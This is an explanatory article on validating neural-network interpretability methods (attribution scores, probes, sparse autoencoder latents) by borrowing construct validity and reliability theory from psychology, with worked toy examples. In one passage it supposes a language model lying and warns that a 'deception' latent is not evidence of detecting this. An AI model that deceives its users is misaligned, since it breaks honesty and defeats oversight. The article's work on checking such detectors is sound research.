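# Validating interpretability methods without ground truth: the use of construct validity

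## What do attribution and concept-extraction methods claim to measure, and why is there no answer key?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods produce explanations, such as a heat map over an image, a ranking of the words in a sentence, or a label for something inside the network. For most networks in use, nobody independently knows the correct explanation, so researchers can't simply check a method's answer against it. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and other traits that no one can observe directly. They developed construct validation, a set of techniques for judging whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, and interpretability researchers can use these techniques too.

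A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is a list of numbers; for a photograph, these are the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. The list passes through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The neurons' values for a given input are called activations. The last layer produces the output, such as scores for "cat" and "dog" or, in a language model, a score for every possible next word. Engineers start with random weights instead of choosing them by hand. A training algorithm then goes through many examples and shifts each weight a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error.

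### Attribution methods

An attribution method gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to one output. Here $f$ is the output and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input. Five methods cover most of the ideas in use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents them in a common notation.

The gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. It can be zero for a feature that matters. If the output rises with a feature and then levels off, and the feature's value is well past that point, a small change has no effect, although removing the feature would lower the output. Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

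Occlusion replaces one feature with a reference value, such as a grey patch or a zero, and records how far the output falls. Integrated gradients needs a whole reference input, the baseline $x'$, which for images is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled:

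$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and baseline values stand in for the rest. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders:

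$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the full set of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

### One function, three answers

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ can serve as a toy network small enough to inspect in full. For the input $(2, 3)$ the output is 6, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

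| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
| Gradient times input | $2 \times 3 = 6$ | $3 \times 2 = 6$ |
| Occlusion | $f(2,3) - f(0,3) = 6$ | $f(2,3) - f(2,0) = 6$ |
| Integrated gradients | $2 \times \int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$ | $3 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$ |
| Shapley values | $(6 + 0)/2 = 3$ | $(0 + 6)/2 = 3$ |

The Shapley row averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, nothing changes because $x_2$ is still at zero, and adding $x_2$ then raises the output by 6. In the other order the roles swap, so each feature averages 3.

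The function is fully known and all the arithmetic is correct. The scores differ because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, in units of output per unit of input. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature. Removing either feature makes the product zero, so each gets the full 6. Those two scores add up to 12, twice the output, which would be an error only if occlusion were supposed to divide up the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do divide it up, and their scores always sum to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline.

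Some of the agreement in the table is specific to the example. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at the same point, where the output is 12, integrated gradients gives $(8, 4)$ and Shapley values give $(6, 6)$.

The baseline matters as much as the formula. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the product function at the input $(1, 1)$ and show that moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ changes the attributions from an even split to $(0, 1)$, because only the second feature then differs from its baseline value. At the input $(2, 3)$, a baseline of $(1, 1)$ gives attributions of $(2, 3)$. A careful analyst could therefore conclude that $x_1$ matters more at this input (by the gradient), that $x_2$ does (by integrated gradients from a baseline of ones), or that neither does (by four methods with a zero baseline).

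Shapley values measure a feature's "importance" without first defining it, and the mathematics cannot supply the definition. They are the only scores that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving equal credit to interchangeable features and none to a feature with no effect. But the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, and $v$ contains the decision about what it means for a feature to be absent. To "remove" an applicant's income from a model that scores loan applicants, for example, an analyst could substitute the incomes of customers in general, or only those of customers who resemble the applicant in every other respect. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two choices agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which incomes, ages and postcodes are not. They conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

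Researchers seldom write the missing definition down. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method. Only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was for. (The language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers, so the figures are approximate, but the gap between them is wide.)

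### Concept-extraction methods

Attribution methods assign scores only to parts of the input. Concept-extraction methods search the network's internals for directions or units and link them to concepts that people can name. They work from the activations at one layer, which form a vector $h$ in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations $h$, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Probes are usually linear, meaning they compute $w \cdot h + b$ and predict that the property is present when the result is positive. If a probe does well on new examples, the property can be recovered from the activations, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

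Concept activation vectors are meant to measure how sensitive a model's output is to a concept. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations for the two sets. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher then calculates how the score for "zebra" changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. This is again a gradient, but with respect to a concept instead of a pixel.

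With both of these the researcher must choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a small network that rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned along with the directions $d_j$, and $m$ is usually much larger than the number of neurons in the layer. Each dictionary entry, with its direction $d_j$ and its activation $z_j$ on each input, is a latent. In the standard version, training minimises

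$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} z_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations, the second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the second penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking every $z_j$ and stretching every $d_j$. After training, a person or a language model reads the inputs on which a latent is most active and names the latent, for example "legal disclaimers" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

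A low loss shows that an SAE has found an economical code for the activations, but the loss doesn't measure what the latents mean. The claim that the latents are the concepts the network itself uses rests on an assumption about how networks store information. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that the user must also choose the sparsity, non-linearity and architecture, and that nobody has spelled out how those choices affect what the latents explain.

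This assumption is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and store many more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts would interfere with one another, but only slightly as long as few were present at once. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If superposition is the cause, reading neurons one by one won't reveal the concepts, and something like an SAE has to separate them first. But other causes are possible. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* includes one in which a network with enough room for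 all its concepts stores them at exact right angles to one another, along directions that do not line up with the neurons.

In 2026, several papers challenged the case for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for Inception v1. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

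The matter is not settled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), grants that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for what counts as "one thing". This concession seems more important than the figure, because counting concepts per neuron requires a rule for telling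 one concept from two. The field has not agreed on such a rule, or on a definition of importance.

### Why there is no answer key

When a bank's conventional software rejects a loan application, a programmer can find the line responsible, because another programmer wrote that line for a reason. Nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network; the training algorithm produced them by reducing error on examples, without any record of what each rule is for.

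People who have a model's weights can read every one, record every activation and rerun the network on any input, so they already have a complete description of its computation. They want an explanation that is much shorter, but they can't tell from a record of billions of multiplications which short summary is right, or whether only one is.

Human judgement is the natural substitute for an answer key. Suppose a network learned to recognise cows from photographs in which they nearly always stand on grass, and came to rely on the grass. Volunteers outline the cow in each test picture, and a researcher scores attribution maps by how well they match the outlines. A map that highlights the grass scores lower than one that highlights the cow, even though the grass is what the network relies on. The outlines record what people find relevant, which may differ from what the network uses. An explanation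 is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it reflects what the model computes, so a plausible explanation may be unfaithful.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, saw the same flaw in a cleverer test, in which researchers pasted an irrelevant object into images and expected a good attribution method to give its pixels a score of zero. This works only if the network ignored the object. If the network used it, the test fails methods that correctly report this and passes methods that miss it. Researchers can do better with small models built to follow a known rule, but the models people want explained are seldom built that way.

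In practice, people still often judge explanations by how plausible they seem. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had experience with these methods. To evaluate their explanations, 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge, while 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common complaints, also at 44.1%. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, in which case the survey would understate these problems.

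### Method, metric and claim

"This explanation has been validated" can refer to the method, the evaluation metric researchers use to grade it, or a particular claim someone draws from its output. The method might be integrated gradients with a black baseline, and the claim might be that a network called a scan malignant because of the edge of the lesion. Evidence that one of the three is valid is not automatically evidence that the others are.

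The evaluation metric is also an instrument with its own assumptions, and it is the easiest one to overlook because it appears to be the standard for judging the others. Zhang and colleagues rejected human annotation as a standard for the accuracy of attribution maps and chose Shapley values instead, replacing missing pixels with the average pixel value. Their metric takes the pixels with the highest (or lowest) attribution scores and puts their average score and an estimate of their average Shapley value on a common scale. The difference between the two is the bias. For the product function above, with zero as the average value, gradient times input gives $(6, 6)$, which on a common scale is identical to the Shapley answer $(3, 3)$, so its bias is zero. The gradient gives $(3, 2)$ and is scored as biased even though it is correct, because it measures the effect of small changes, whereas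 Shapley values divide credit among the inputs.

Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by noting that their metric does not simply favour Shapley-based methods. By that metric, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, is less biased than DeepSHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values. This is a fair reply to a charge of favouritism, but it does not show that Shapley values with average-coloured pixels are the right standard, because DeepSHAP may just be the poorer approximation to them.

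Other metrics use different standards. Researchers may randomise a model's weights and check that the explanation changes, delete the top-scoring features and see how the output changes, or retrain the model without those features. These are all called faithfulness tests, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that they measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others. In their literature survey, 56% of the papers reported a faithfulness evaluation, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test each paper ran.

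People usually act on the claim, and it needs the most support. A metric averaged over ten thousand images describes how well a method does in general, but a doctor wants to know about one scan. Claims also tend to go beyond what the method measured. Suppose a researcher finds an SAE latent that is active on passages about lying and labels it "deception". The researcher can check the label with an automated interpretability score, for which one language model writes a description of the latent and another tests how well the description predicts when the latent is active. A high score is good evidence that the latent is active on text about lying. Using the latent to detect when a model is itself lying requires different evidence, because a model can write truthfully about lies and can lie while writing about something else, such as the weather.

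## How does psychology validate a test of something nobody can observe?

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by comparing it with a criterion, an outside measure they already trusted. An employer can give applicants a block-sorting test and see a year later whether the high scorers do better work. A teacher can instead list the words pupils should know and check that a spelling test samples them fairly. Neither approach works for anxiety, because nobody has a complete list of what counts as anxiety or a trusted instrument for measuring it. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they say an attribution map shows "importance" or a latent represents "deception".

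### Tests without a criterion

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate tests of attributes that nobody can observe, such as anxiety. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that decided what evidence test publishers should provide. They called an unobserved attribute a construct, hence the name construct validation.

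They argued that a criterion may be no better than the test. In one of their examples, patients look at a figure made of dots, and a psychologist takes counting the dots as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". The psychologist checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better evidence of rigidity than counting dots, so the ratings are just a second fallible measure, as are volunteers' outlines of the cow in a photograph.

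Cronbach and Meehl also imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) That correlation is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might also sweat at the news. In their example, the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. These low correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a test of ambition should correlate with career aims.

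A poor criterion can still be a useful place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took the thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer proved more consistent than touch and fit simpler laws, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. People now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Human judgement could be a similar temporary criterion in interpretability, provided that something better eventually replaces it.

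### A nomological network for "negation"

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. They called the set of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs with each other (anxiety makes concentration harder), some connect constructs with observations (anxious people's palms sweat), and some connect observations with each other. At least some must involve observations, or nobody could test the network. To validate a test, a researcher adds the claim "this test measures anxiety" to the network, works out what should be observed if the claim is true, and checks whether it is.

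The same procedure works for the claim "this latent represents negation". A researcher could start with these four predictions:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | What the latent may track instead |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is active on "not", "never", "nobody" and "without" | It is active only on "not" | A single word |
| It is active on "The film was not bad" and inactive on "The film was terrible" | It is active on the second sentence | Negative opinions |
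| It is inactive on "Has she ever had any money?" | It is active on such questions | The contexts that allow "ever" and "any", which include both negations and questions |
| Setting it to zero while the model reads "The door is not open, so the door is" makes "open" a more likely next word | The probabilities stay the same | Something that accompanies negation but plays no part in this prediction |

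The third prediction comes from linguistics, and someone who had looked only at the latent's most active examples might not have thought of it. A theory of the construct is useful in practice because it helps researchers think of rival explanations to rule out.

The researcher also has to define negation. If one person counts "He failed to arrive" as negation and another doesn't, the same activation supports the label for the first and undermines it for the second. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of "aggressiveness", which one psychologist may use only for open attacks on others and another may extend to repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test works can convince the first that it fails. Mechanistic Validity, an undated website that applies such ideas to the inner workings of models, adds that researchers should name the measure, the threshold and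 the dataset before collecting evidence. A prediction such as "mostly inactive on questions" is too vague to be proved wrong.

Suppose the fourth prediction fails, and setting the latent to zero changes nothing. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for such a result, and one failed prediction isn't enough to tell which is right. The latent may not represent negation. The theory may be wrong, for instance because the model stores negation in several places and can work without any one of them. Or the experiment may have been faulty, perhaps because the model's output depended on "door" and "open" whether or not the sentence contained "not".

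This leaves a lot of room for excuses, so Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data after any change to the theory or the test. The rule matters even more for latents because they are so easy to rename. A researcher who finds that the "negation" latent doesn't activate on "without" can rename it "explicit negation", and the new name will fit the old data perfectly. But the new name has no support until it is tested on new sentences.

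They also advise estimating how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than asking whether the test "is valid". Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, and creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, the same step gives a tentative lower bound of 36%. A researcher could do the same calculation for the negation latent, using sentences in which negation and negative opinion vary independently.

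Interpretability has at least one construct with a well-developed network, the induction head. This is a component of a language model that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Mechanistic Validity lists four predictions that come with calling a component an induction head: a particular attention pattern, a helper component in an earlier layer, better predictions on repeated sequences, and a sudden change in the loss during training. Most latent labels have far less support, often only the examples that suggested the label.

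Psychology's own record is mixed. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that the field's theories are too vague to count as networks and calls them "nomological sketchwork". Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, which leaves the construct validity of many popular measures unknown. Interpretability researchers can borrow the procedure, but they shouldn't assume that psychologists routinely follow it.

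### Validating interpretations and uses

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built a general theory around this idea. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people take because of it. On this view, criterion studies, content studies and all other kinds of study provide evidence for one overall judgement, which can change as evidence comes in. The current professional standards, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

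Messick describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. A test may cover too little of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Its scores may also reflect something other than the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance, as when a history test with difficult wording partly measures reading. A negation latent has the first problem if it misses "without" and the second if it responds to bad reviews.

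Attribution maps can miss part of what they are meant to measure, and they can also measure something else. The gradient misses features whose effect has levelled off, so it covers too little of what people usually mean by importance. Integrated gradients with a black baseline partly measures how far each pixel is from black, because the formula multiplies by the distance between the pixel and the baseline. Every black pixel therefore gets a score of exactly zero, so if the model relies on a black pupil to recognize an eye, the map can't show this.

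Some measurement specialists objected when Messick included social consequences in validity, because they thought it overloaded the concept. Messick claimed that harm makes an interpretation invalid only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a bank uses attribution scores to explain refusals, and an applicant is upset to learn, correctly, that the model penalised a missed payment. The applicant's distress raises a question of policy, not validity. But if the explanation names the missed payment only because of the analyst's choice of baseline, the distress is evidence against the interpretation.

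Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, suggests that researchers begin by writing out the whole argument that leads from a test performance to a conclusion or decision, and then check each step. The steps usually include scoring, generalisation (would a different sample of questions give a similar result?), extrapolation (does the result hold outside the test?) and a decision.

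For the bank's explanation, scoring computes a number for each feature from the model and the application, and it depends on the baseline and on correct code. Generalisation requires the number to stay about the same when the analyst changes something that should not matter, such as which past customers supply the replacement values. Extrapolation uses the number to predict how the model would treat real applications with a different payment history. The decision is what the bank tells the applicant to do. For the negation latent, scoring would measure its activations on test sentences, generalisation would extend the result to other negated sentences, and extrapolation would extend it to what the model does with negation. The decision would be some use of the result, such as warning that the model has misread a contract. Kane's approach makes it hard to overlook the decision after validating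 the scoring thoroughly.

This approach can still miss a step that nobody wrote down. Messick gives an example from Kane's earlier work, a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but not the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Adding up the pixel scores for a region of an attribution map can cause a similar problem, because large positive and negative values can cancel out and leave a total near zero for a region that strongly affects the output.

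### Validity as a causal fact

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid but doesn't make it valid. A thermometer, for example, was a valid measure of temperature before anyone could explain why it worked, because heat made the mercury expand.

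Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory?*, review the reasons that Borsboom and colleagues gave for distrusting correlations. If correlations fixed what a test measures, two attributes that always rose and fell together would have to be the same attribute. And if every rod in a workshop happened to have the same length, no correlation between length and readings on a metre stick could be calculated, yet the stick would still measure length. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score. Ramminger and Jacobs illustrate the difference with a questionnaire item about conscientiousness. Followers of Cronbach and Meehl would predict that answers correlate with punctuality. Borsboom and colleagues would ask for a theory of answering, perhaps that conscientious people read the item more carefully, notice an ambiguity in it and so answer differently.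 (Ramminger and Jacobs note that Borsboom's own position has since changed.)

For an SAE latent, part of this theory is already established, because the SAE computes the latent's activation from the model's activations by a known formula. A researcher still has to show that the model has an internal state that stands for negation, and that this state drives the latent. The fourth prediction in the table doesn't quite test this, because setting the latent to zero shows whether the latent's direction affects the model's output. The causal view also requires changing whether the model treats a sentence as negated, for example by editing an earlier layer, and checking whether the latent's activation changes accordingly.

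The gradient used in attribution methods is a valid measure of local slope, but nobody can say whether it is a valid measure of importance until "importance" is defined.

### Where the verdicts differ

People usually deny things that someone might have expected ("The trains are not running"), so negation often comes with surprise. Suppose a latent responds to surprise, but surprise and negation always occur together in the test sentences. Cronbach and Meehl would let a researcher provisionally label the latent "negation", and Messick would say the evidence so far supports that interpretation well. Borsboom and colleagues would say the latent never measured negation and the evidence was misleading. All of them would agree that the next experiment is to find sentences with surprise but no negation, but they disagree about what the researcher may claim before then.

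The two views differ more sharply if a model has no single state for negation, only separate habits for words such as "not" and "never". A probe might still predict very well from the activations whether a sentence is negated. Cronbach and Meehl accept constructs that merely summarise a cluster of observations, so they could accept "the model's representation of negation" as a useful summary. On the causal view, the probe can't be a valid measure of that representation, however accurate it is, because the representation doesn't exist.

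Suppose the bank's gradient for income is correct, and an employee concludes from it that another £5,000 a year would have got the applicant the loan. On the causal view, the measurement is valid. Under Kane's approach, the conclusion fails at the extrapolation step, because the model's output may level off long before the increase reaches £5,000. An engineer could still use the same gradient to debug the model.

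### Which account suits interpretability?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts on the related question of whether benchmark scores show that a language model can "reason". He treats Messick and Kane as one tradition and favours Cronbach and Meehl's account.

Freiesleben objects to the causal account because it requires reasoning to exist inside the model as a real attribute, which is hard to defend from behaviour alone. This objection doesn't transfer well to interpretability. A benchmark can be useful even if "reasoning" is only a convenient name for a pattern of behaviour, but someone who says that a latent represents negation is making a claim about the inside of the model, and that claim is false if there is no such internal state. Freiesleben considers whether interpretability could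 supply the missing evidence that capabilities exist, and replies that so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Interpretability researchers can't use such evidence to validate their own methods without circularity. But they mostly claim to find narrow things, so they have less to prove under the causal account than someone measuring reasoning does.

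Messick and Kane's approach is useful for checking what people infer from a score but, as Freiesleben objects, offers little help in defining what the score measures. Interpretability badly needs that help. Most of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed never formally defined what their explanations were for, and Kane's steps would not have supplied the definition.

Freiesleben also answers the complaint that these networks are only sketches. Psychologists have thin networks partly because they can't give the same people hundreds of tests, whereas running another benchmark on the same language model is easy. Repeated testing is even easier in interpretability, where a researcher can test a latent on a million sentences overnight.

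His suggestion to start from theories of human abilities is riskier. It makes sense for benchmarks, because readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. But a model may divide up language in ways that match no human concept, and a nomological network made only of human concepts would favour explanations that sound plausible to people. Linguistics offers good predictions about negation, but a latent that fails them may still be tracking something real that has no name.

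Interpretability seems to need both Cronbach and Meehl's network, to define its constructs, and the causal account's requirement that something inside the model correspond to them. The two are more compatible than the debate suggests, because Cronbach and Meehl wanted experiments as well as correlations. They cited a study in which brain surgery made patients worse at a maze test but not at ordinary verbal tests. The study's author took this as evidence that the mazes measured planning. Freiesleben also allows that the accounts can complement each other. Kane's steps become most useful later, when someone wants to act on a finding.

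### From people to models

The vocabulary of psychological testing needs some translation.

| Psychological testing | Interpretability | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A model, or one model's activations on one input | Researchers can compare millions of inputs but usually only a few models, often closely related ones |
| Item (a question on a test) | An input or prompt | Test writers design items to bring out a trait; researchers often read latents from whatever text is available |
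| Trait | What the score should reflect, such as a feature's importance or the representation of negation | Psychologists usually name the trait before writing the test; an SAE latent gets its name after training |
| Method | An attribution method, a probe or an SAE | An SAE also determines how many latents there are to name |
| Score | An attribution value or a latent's activation | An evaluation metric gives a score too, but to a method or a label |

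The first row causes the most confusion. Psychologists normally compute correlations across people. The correlation in "this latent correlates with negation" is computed across inputs to a single model, which is more like following one person through a thousand situations. It isn't evidence that other models have a similar latent.

SAE latents are also more like the factors that psychologists extract from large tables of correlations than like a test written to measure a chosen trait. Cronbach and Meehl accepted factors as a convenient way to describe data, but wrote that anyone who called them "real dimensions" of the mind took on a substantial burden of proof. Anyone who calls latents the model's own concepts takes on the same burden.

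The biggest difference is that researchers can manipulate a model in ways that psychologists cannot manipulate a person. They routinely switch off a latent for a single question and then restore it exactly, although the edited model may end up in a state that it would never reach by itself. They can also copy the model. Borsboom recalls a lecturer who introduced classical test theory by imagining that he brainwashed people between tests, so that they could take the same test repeatedly without remembering it. A fresh copy of a model likewise remembers nothing of the previous run. But with the same input and settings it will normally produce the same activations too, so researchers learn about a method's consistency only if they change something between runs, such as the random seed used to train the SAE.

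## Do the methods and their metrics give the same result twice?

If a researcher scores the same latent on a new sample of text, or retrains an SAE from a different random seed, the result should stay about the same. Psychologists call this reliability. They usually check it before validity, because a score that changes with every repetition is a poor measure of a stable property.

### Observed scores, true scores and error

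Classical test theory treats every observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score and an error:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score $T$ is the average that endless repetitions of the measurement would give, and $E$ is the difference between one measurement and that average. A true score can still be incorrect. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high has a true score three kilograms too high.

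Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Nobody observes $T$, but the correlation between two repetitions estimates $\rho$ as long as their errors are unrelated. Mechanistic Validity gives the conventional thresholds: an instrument below 0.5 is too noisy to support conclusions, 0.7 is acceptable, and 0.9 is enough to interpret small differences. Because $\rho$ is a ratio, it also depends on how much the things being measured differ. A scale that is typically off by half a kilogram ranks adults by weight almost perfectly but ranks newborns badly, because newborns' weights differ by only about half a kilogram.

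Random error also hides relationships. If the true scores on two instruments correlate at $r_T$, the observed scores correlate at only

$$r_{XY} = r_T\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

If two evaluation metrics have true scores that correlate at 0.9 and each metric has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.45$. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities could easily conclude that the metrics measure different things. Dividing 0.45 by 0.5 recovers the 0.9, but this correction is useless when reliability is near zero, and it assumes that the two metrics' errors are unrelated. Metrics that score the same small sample of text may share errors, which can raise the observed correlation instead.

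Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of a total over $k$ items, such as the questions in a test:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha goes up. Suppose a researcher scores a few hundred latents on ten batches of text, and the scores from any two batches correlate at 0.2. If the batch scores have equal variances, alpha is 0.71, and with forty such batches it is 0.91. Enough weakly related items will always produce a high alpha, so a high alpha shows that the total is stable, but not that the batches all measure the same thing.

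The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares differences between things with differences between repeated scores for the same thing:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

An ordinary correlation is unaffected by a shift that changes every score equally, but the most common versions of the ICC treat that shift as error. If three latents score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on one sample of text and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on another, the correlation between the samples is 1, but the simplest version of the ICC is 0.28. ICC estimates can also fall slightly below zero.

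Alpha and the ICC each combine all the error into one number. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed in 1972, splits the error by source. Mechanistic Validity points out that researchers can use the split to see what to fix. Adding prompts will help if most of the error comes from the choice of prompts, but not if it comes from the random seed.

### Metrics for attribution maps

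Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these ideas to the metrics used to grade attribution maps. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and made maps for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

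Tomsett and colleagues graded every map with three metrics. The first replaces pixels one after another, starting with those the map ranks highest, and averages the fall in the classifier's confidence, so a large fall is good. The second does the same starting with the lowest-ranked pixels, so a small fall is good. The third replaces each pixel on its own and correlates the pixel's attribution with the change in the output. For all three, they tried replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and with random colours.

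They treated each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha (a different statistic from Cronbach's):

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so a value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking and 0 means that the rankings are random. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, whose rank was more predictable, the highest value was 0.37. The single-pixel metric never got above 0.18.

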